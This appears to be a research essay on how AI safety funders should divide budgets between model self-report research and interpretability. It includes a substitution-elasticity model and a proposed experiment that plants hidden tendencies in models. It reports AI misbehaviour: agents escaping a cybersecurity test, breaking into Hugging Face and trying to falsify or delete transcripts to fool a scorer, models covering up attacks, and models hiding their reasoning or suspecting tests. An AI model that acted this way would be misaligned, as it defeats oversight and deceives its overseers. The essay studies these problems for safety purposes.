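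The team still thinks reverse-engineering might work with enough time and money, and calls it "one bet among several". But sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away, and there is much more to explain now that models take many steps and use tools. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes sparse autoencoders as good at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know what they are looking for.

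Some researchers think this way of choosing projects is a mistake. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that requiring every project to show a route to impact within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both can be right, and a funder who agrees with the critic can set aside some money for open-ended work. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but warns against concluding that people should "massively scale down our investment in mech interp".

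Anthropic's interpretability team announced similar priorities a year after DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on breaking models into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that is likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In particular, it wants to catch misaligned thinking that a model never puts into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

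One of the main reasons is that researchers may soon learn less from reading what models write. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has also had to investigate cases where its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up what they had done.

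Written reasoning differs from self-report because a model produces it while working, not in answer to a question about itself. If a model thinks silently, a researcher could inspect its activations or ask it afterwards what it was thinking. Lindsey gives silent thinking as a reason to improve inspection, which makes sense if the worry is concealment. But the trend toward silent thinking also makes good self-reports more valuable.

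### What outside funders offer

Public and philanthropic funders rarely separate the two lines of research. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. According to Granted AI, a grant-search service, Coefficient Giving expected to spend roughly $40 million through a call for technical safety research and was open to spending substantially more. Longterm Wiki says the call dates from 2025 and covers 21 research areas, including "model transparency", which is close to interpretability, and "LLM psychology", which is the closest to self-report.

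In 2026, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences ran a call for interpretability work on detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, with the possibility of much more if the pilot went well. It wanted tools that beat methods without access to a model's parameters, which is a demanding condition because interpretability tools did not help predict the effects of prompt edits in CHIVE. The call also mentioned training models to report their intentions and goals, so a self-report project could have applied. But it excluded general-purpose auditing techniques with no explicit link to deception.

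*Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* describes a broader call from the same funder, with grants of up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the other.

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *The Alignment Project* that it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which also promised a second round, but the institute now considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports that the first round drew over 800 applications, from fields as varied as learning theory and economics, so demand clearly exceeds the available funding.

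| Programme | Amount | Money for self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | About $40 million in total | A related research area, but no separate sum |
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability | $300,000 to $1 million per project | A possible method, but no separate sum |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more, per project | No separate sum |
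| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Over £27 million in total | No separate sum |

None of these programmes publishes a figure for introspection, so nobody can work out the current split from them. Staff numbers are not much more useful. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability, but many of them could reasonably count as working on self-report too.

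Private money could also change which grants are worth making. In November 2026, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had held talks with the interpretability company Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. If companies pay for the interpretability tools they need, a grant for similar tools adds less. Long-term reverse-engineering is a better candidate for outside money in this respect, because DeepMind and Anthropic now put less effort into it.

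### A model of the split

Economists have a standard formula for dividing a budget between two inputs that can partly replace each other. It assumes a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. Let R be the amount of self-report research and N the amount of interpretability research, and give them equal weight:

value = (½ × R^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × N^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

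When σ is close to 0, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are useless without the other. When σ is very large, either can do the other's job. (At exactly σ = 1 the exponents break down, and the formula becomes the square root of R × N.)

A funder gets the most from a budget when the last dollar spent on each input adds the same value. In this formula, that happens when:

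R ÷ N = (cost of a unit of N ÷ cost of a unit of R)^σ

Suppose a unit of interpretability costs four times as much as a unit of self-report. Then the funder should buy 4^σ units of self-report for each unit of interpretability. Each of those units costs a quarter as much, so:

spending on self-report ÷ spending on interpretability = 4^σ ÷ 4 = 4^(σ−1)

The following example applies this to an invented budget of $1.2 million, assuming a unit of self-report research costs $100,000 and a unit of interpretability research costs $400,000.

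| σ | Share spent on self-report | Units of self-report | Units of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 94% | 11.3 | 0.18 |

In the top row, self-report gets only a third of the money even though it is the cheaper input. When σ is below 1, a funder who can buy plenty of self-reports soon runs short of ways to check them, so the next dollar does more good in interpretability. If the price of self-report fell by another factor of four, to $25,000 a unit, its share at σ = 0.5 would fall from a third to a fifth. The funder would still get more of it, 9.6 units instead of 4, while freeing $160,000 for interpretability. At σ = 3, the same price cut would raise self-report's share to over 99%.

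A funder can agree with the replacement view that self-report research is cheap and still conclude that interpretability should get more money, because the decision depends on whether the two are complements or substitutes.

"Complements" and "substitutes" have slightly different meanings here from their everyday ones. In this formula, more of one input always raises the value of adding the other, unless they are perfect substitutes. Economists also call the inputs complements when σ is below 1, meaning that cheaper self-report shifts money towards interpretability, and substitutes when σ is above 1, meaning that it shifts money away.

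### What a wrong guess costs

Nobody has measured σ for these two kinds of research, and measuring it would be hard. So a funder has to choose a split without knowing which row of the table applies. The next table shows how much of the attainable value each split would deliver.

| Share spent on self-report | If σ is really 0.5 | If σ is really 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (best for σ = 0.5) | 100% | 67% |
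| 44% | 96% | 76% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 94% (best for σ = 3) | 13% | 100% |

A funder who wrongly assumes substitution loses about 87% of the value, while one who wrongly assumes complementarity loses about 33%. The first loses more because they end up with 11.3 units of self-report and almost nothing to check it with. The second buys more interpretability than necessary, but that work still has some value. If both values of σ seem equally likely, the best single choice is to spend about 44% of the budget on self-report, which yields about 86% of the value on average.

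These numbers depend heavily on the inputs, so they shouldn't be taken too seriously. If a unit of each kind of research cost the same, an even split would be best whatever σ was, and guessing σ wrong would cause no loss. The 87% also depends on comparing two rather extreme cases. If the funder had assumed σ = 2 instead of 3, self-report would have received 80% of the money and the loss would have been 58%.

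The assumption of equal weights matters even more. If interpretability had three times the weight of self-report, self-report's share would be 22% at σ = 0.5, 25% at σ = 1 and 37% at σ = 3, compared with 94% at σ = 3 under equal weights. So a funder who is sure that the two are substitutes could still make a large mistake by overestimating the value of self-reports.

It's also unclear what counts as a unit. It could be a trained model, a validated question or a year of work, and each choice would give a different cost ratio. And the formula treats all units of an input as equally useful, although an experiment that edits activations to test whether a model suspects it is being tested is a much better check on a self-report than another catalogue of features.

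The shares apply to the whole field's spending, too, and not to each funder's. Suppose others already spend $9 million on interpretability and $1 million on self-report, and a new funder has $2 million. At σ = 0.5, the best total would be $8 million and $4 million. The new funder should therefore give all $2 million to self-report, even though the two are complements and interpretability deserves most of the money overall. (These figures are invented as well. The real ones would be worth knowing, and funders could produce them by tagging their grants.)

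### Four outcomes and their splits

A funder needs a third budget line, besides self-report and interpretability, for experiments that plant behaviours in a model or edit its prompts. These experiments are useful for self-report, for interpretability, and for outside models that learn from them to describe another model. The table includes the outside models under this third line too.

These splits are judgements based on the formula and the experiments so far, and a difference of ten percentage points either way would be easy to defend. No funder or laboratory has published splits like these.

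| If it turns out that … | Self-report | Behavioural experiments and outside models | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports are reliable, and behaviour is enough to check them | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Reports are reliable only where internals confirm them | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Models have no privileged access | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Reports fail when models have reason to mislead | 15% | 25% | 60% |

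**Reports are reliable, and behaviour is enough to check them.** In this case σ is high. The formula would give self-report nearly the whole budget, but 30% should go to the planted behaviours and prompt edits that make the checks possible. Most of the self-report money should go to testing how far accuracy carries over from the behaviours used in training to new ones, because that determines how many questions one validation can cover. Interpretability keeps 20% for beliefs and other states that leave no clear trace in behaviour.

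Training models to explain themselves might not need philanthropic money for long. Li hopes it will become a standard part of development once the training data gets cheaper, since developers want more capable models and self-explanation is a capability. Companies would then pay for it themselves. One obstacle could be that the training makes models worse at their ordinary work, which Li lists as an open question and outsiders could usefully study.

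**Reports are reliable only where internals confirm them.** Here σ is low, and the one-third share from the formula is a fair guide. The important choice is between kinds of interpretability. Funders should favour methods that intervene on a model over ones that only read it, at least until the reading methods get better at identifying causes. They should also fund self-report and interpretability together, because unchecked reports would be unusable. A simple way to do this is to require each self-report project to include a check against the model's internals, funded by the same grant.

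**Models have no privileged access.** In this case, the formula needs a new input more than a new σ. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes what that input might be. Transluce, an AI oversight research organisation, plans to train one model on a large and varied set of experiments on another. It would then train that model on oversight tasks with verified answers, and finally teach it to answer ordinary questions, such as whether the other model has an objective it wouldn't admit to.

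So far this is only a plan, but it would use much of the same data as research on self-report, which makes it a good hedge. A funder who pays for thousands of prompt-edit experiments can use the results to train either the model itself or an outsider, and will lose little if the first choice turns out to be wrong. Self-report would keep a small share of the budget because it is convenient and because models may have privileged access to states that nobody has tested.

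Interpretability keeps 40% of the budget in the table for two reasons. Its share includes outside models that read activations, and an outside observer trained on behaviour has the same blind spot as any behavioural test.

**Reports fail when models have reason to mislead.** In this outcome, reports about cereals or coding mistakes could be excellent even if reports about sabotage were worthless. Self-report would carry less weight because it would be much less useful for the questions that matter most to safety, though the two kinds of research wouldn't necessarily be complements or substitutes.

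In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident shows how a motive to mislead can arise. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and they researched ways to falsify, edit or delete them. METR found small-scale successes in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out having missed better attempts.

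Behavioural checks get weaker in this outcome as well, as the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. Most of the interpretability money should therefore go to suppressing models' suspicion that they are being tested, detecting thoughts they don't write down, and finding the causes of actual incidents. The money for behavioural experiments should go to studying planted behaviours that models have learned to hide.

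Self-report research keeps 15% of the budget, because even unreliable self-reports can suggest where to look. In this outcome, a model's confession is also much more informative than a denial, provided that false confessions are rare.

Different outcomes can hold for different questions. A model might report its simple preferences reliably, yet have no privileged access to its long answers and mislead people about its faults. A funder with a particular use in mind should follow the row that fits it. If the concern is loan decisions, for example, the bottom row hardly matters.

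### Build the checks first

Whichever answer is right, there is a good case for funding checks before anyone relies on self-reports. A developer who trains a model to describe itself and only then builds a test will find it hard to keep the test separate from the training. The test should cover kinds of behaviour that the training never included, so somebody has to set these aside before training starts.

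Relying on self-reports too early would also do damage that later research couldn't easily repair. If a company drops its other safeguards and just asks the model, it stops collecting the evidence that would show the model's answers to be wrong. Keeping a good check that later proves unnecessary costs comparatively little.

For a funder who is unsure, staffing may be another reason to avoid sharp cuts to interpretability more than sharp cuts to self-report. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that a few dozen people work on pragmatic interpretability, and a funder who stopped supporting them could not quickly get them back. Self-report research should be easier to expand at short notice because it mostly uses skills that are common among people who train language models. This argument rests on a guess about the labour market.

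Paying in stages also helps with the uncertainty about σ. Suppose a funder spends half the budget now, with 44% of it going to self-report, and the other half after finding out whether σ is 0.5 or 3. If σ is 0.5, the second half can correct the split completely. If σ is 3, the second half can all go to self-report, which brings self-report's share of the whole budget to 72% and delivers 93% of the attainable value. The average over the two cases is about 97%, compared with 86% for a funder who spends everything at once. This ignores the downside of waiting, which is considerable when models change every few months. But research grants usually run for one to three years anyway, so a review halfway through wouldn't add much delay.

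### Money doesn't buy access

Most grant recipients cannot do some of the most important work, however much funding they receive, because only the developers can work with the internals of Claude or GPT-6.2. Shiller's point about closed models therefore applies to much of this research.

The investigation at OpenAI is an extreme case. Henry reports that METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site with about 1,300 transcripts. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation" or "interpretability". So the investigators relied on what the agents had written at the time, some of it falsified. They had no interpretability and no self-report in the sense of answers to their own questions.

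More interpretability funding might not have helped much. Google DeepMind had warned that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps in complicated environments, which is roughly what the incident involved. OpenAI believed that its existing system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Switching on that system, the cheapest safeguard, might have done more good than either line of research.

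In the formula, poor access makes interpretability more expensive for outsiders. At σ = 0.5, a higher price would mean spending a larger share on it, but that advice fails when no amount of money can buy the research. A funder would do better to pay for access. It could support placements inside AI companies, or make a grant conditional on a developer agreeing to run the grantee's experiments on its models. It could also press developers to preserve any model involved in a serious incident, including its internals, so that investigators could question and examine it later. Where none of that is possible, open models are the only option, and grantees should say that the results may not hold for the strongest models.

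### The experiment to pay for first

A good experiment could be worth a substantial part of the budget. In the earlier example, a funder who thinks σ = 0.5 and σ = 3 are equally likely gets 86% of the attainable value on average. Knowing σ would raise that to 100%. Because value in this formula is proportional to the budget, the funder should be willing to spend up to 14% of the budget to find out, or $1.4 million of a $10 million budget. An experiment that pointed to the right answer only 80% of the time would be worth about 5%, or nearly $500,000.

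A single experiment won't measure σ, but it could show which of the four outcomes holds for the questions a safety team cares about. The most useful experiment would test whether reports stay accurate when a model has something to lose by telling the truth. If they don't, a funder following the top row of the table should cut self-report from 50% to 15% and triple the share for interpretability. Mistaking the third outcome for the first would waste less money, because an outside model could use the same experimental data.

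The parts already exist, though nobody seems to have put them together in this way:

1. Train many copies of an open model to have different hidden tendencies. Teach half of them that admitting the tendency has a cost, for example by rewarding them for passing an audit. Plant the tendencies in several ways, since the method affects how easy they are to find.
2. Using some of the copies, train three describers on the same known answers. One is the model itself, one is an outside model that reads its transcripts, and one is an explainer that reads its activations.
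3. Test all three on kinds of tendency that were not in their training, and on thousands of cases with nothing to report.
4. Where a report is accurate, suppress the tendency inside the model, leave the prompt unchanged, and see whether the report changes too.

If the model described itself accurately in both halves and did better than the outside model, that would favour the first or second outcome, depending on whether the researchers could have identified the good reports from behaviour alone. If the outside model did just as well, the third outcome would be more likely. If the model did well only when honesty was not penalised, that would support the fourth, and the explainer's score would show whether today's interpretability tools could replace self-reports. If those tools failed too, the money should go to developing better ones rather than using the current ones more widely.

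The last step, which tests for causal bypassing, is the hardest because researchers would need to know how to suppress a tendency that may not correspond to any single vector. A team that can't do it should still run the first three steps.

A single grant of the size that Schmidt Sciences offers would probably cover the experiment. At CHIVE's $1 to $2 per investigation, 5,000 investigations would cost $5,000 to $10,000. Staff, training and running the models under study would cost much more. This is an estimate made without figures from anyone who has tried the experiment.

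Models with planted motives may still lie differently from models that acquired a motive by accident. A positive result would therefore justify working with a developer on a follow-up that tests its frontier model on a state that arises without planting, such as suspicion of being tested. A negative result would be more useful immediately, because if a model can't report honestly on a simple tendency when it has a small reason to hide it, there is little reason to expect better from a model with a goal of its own.
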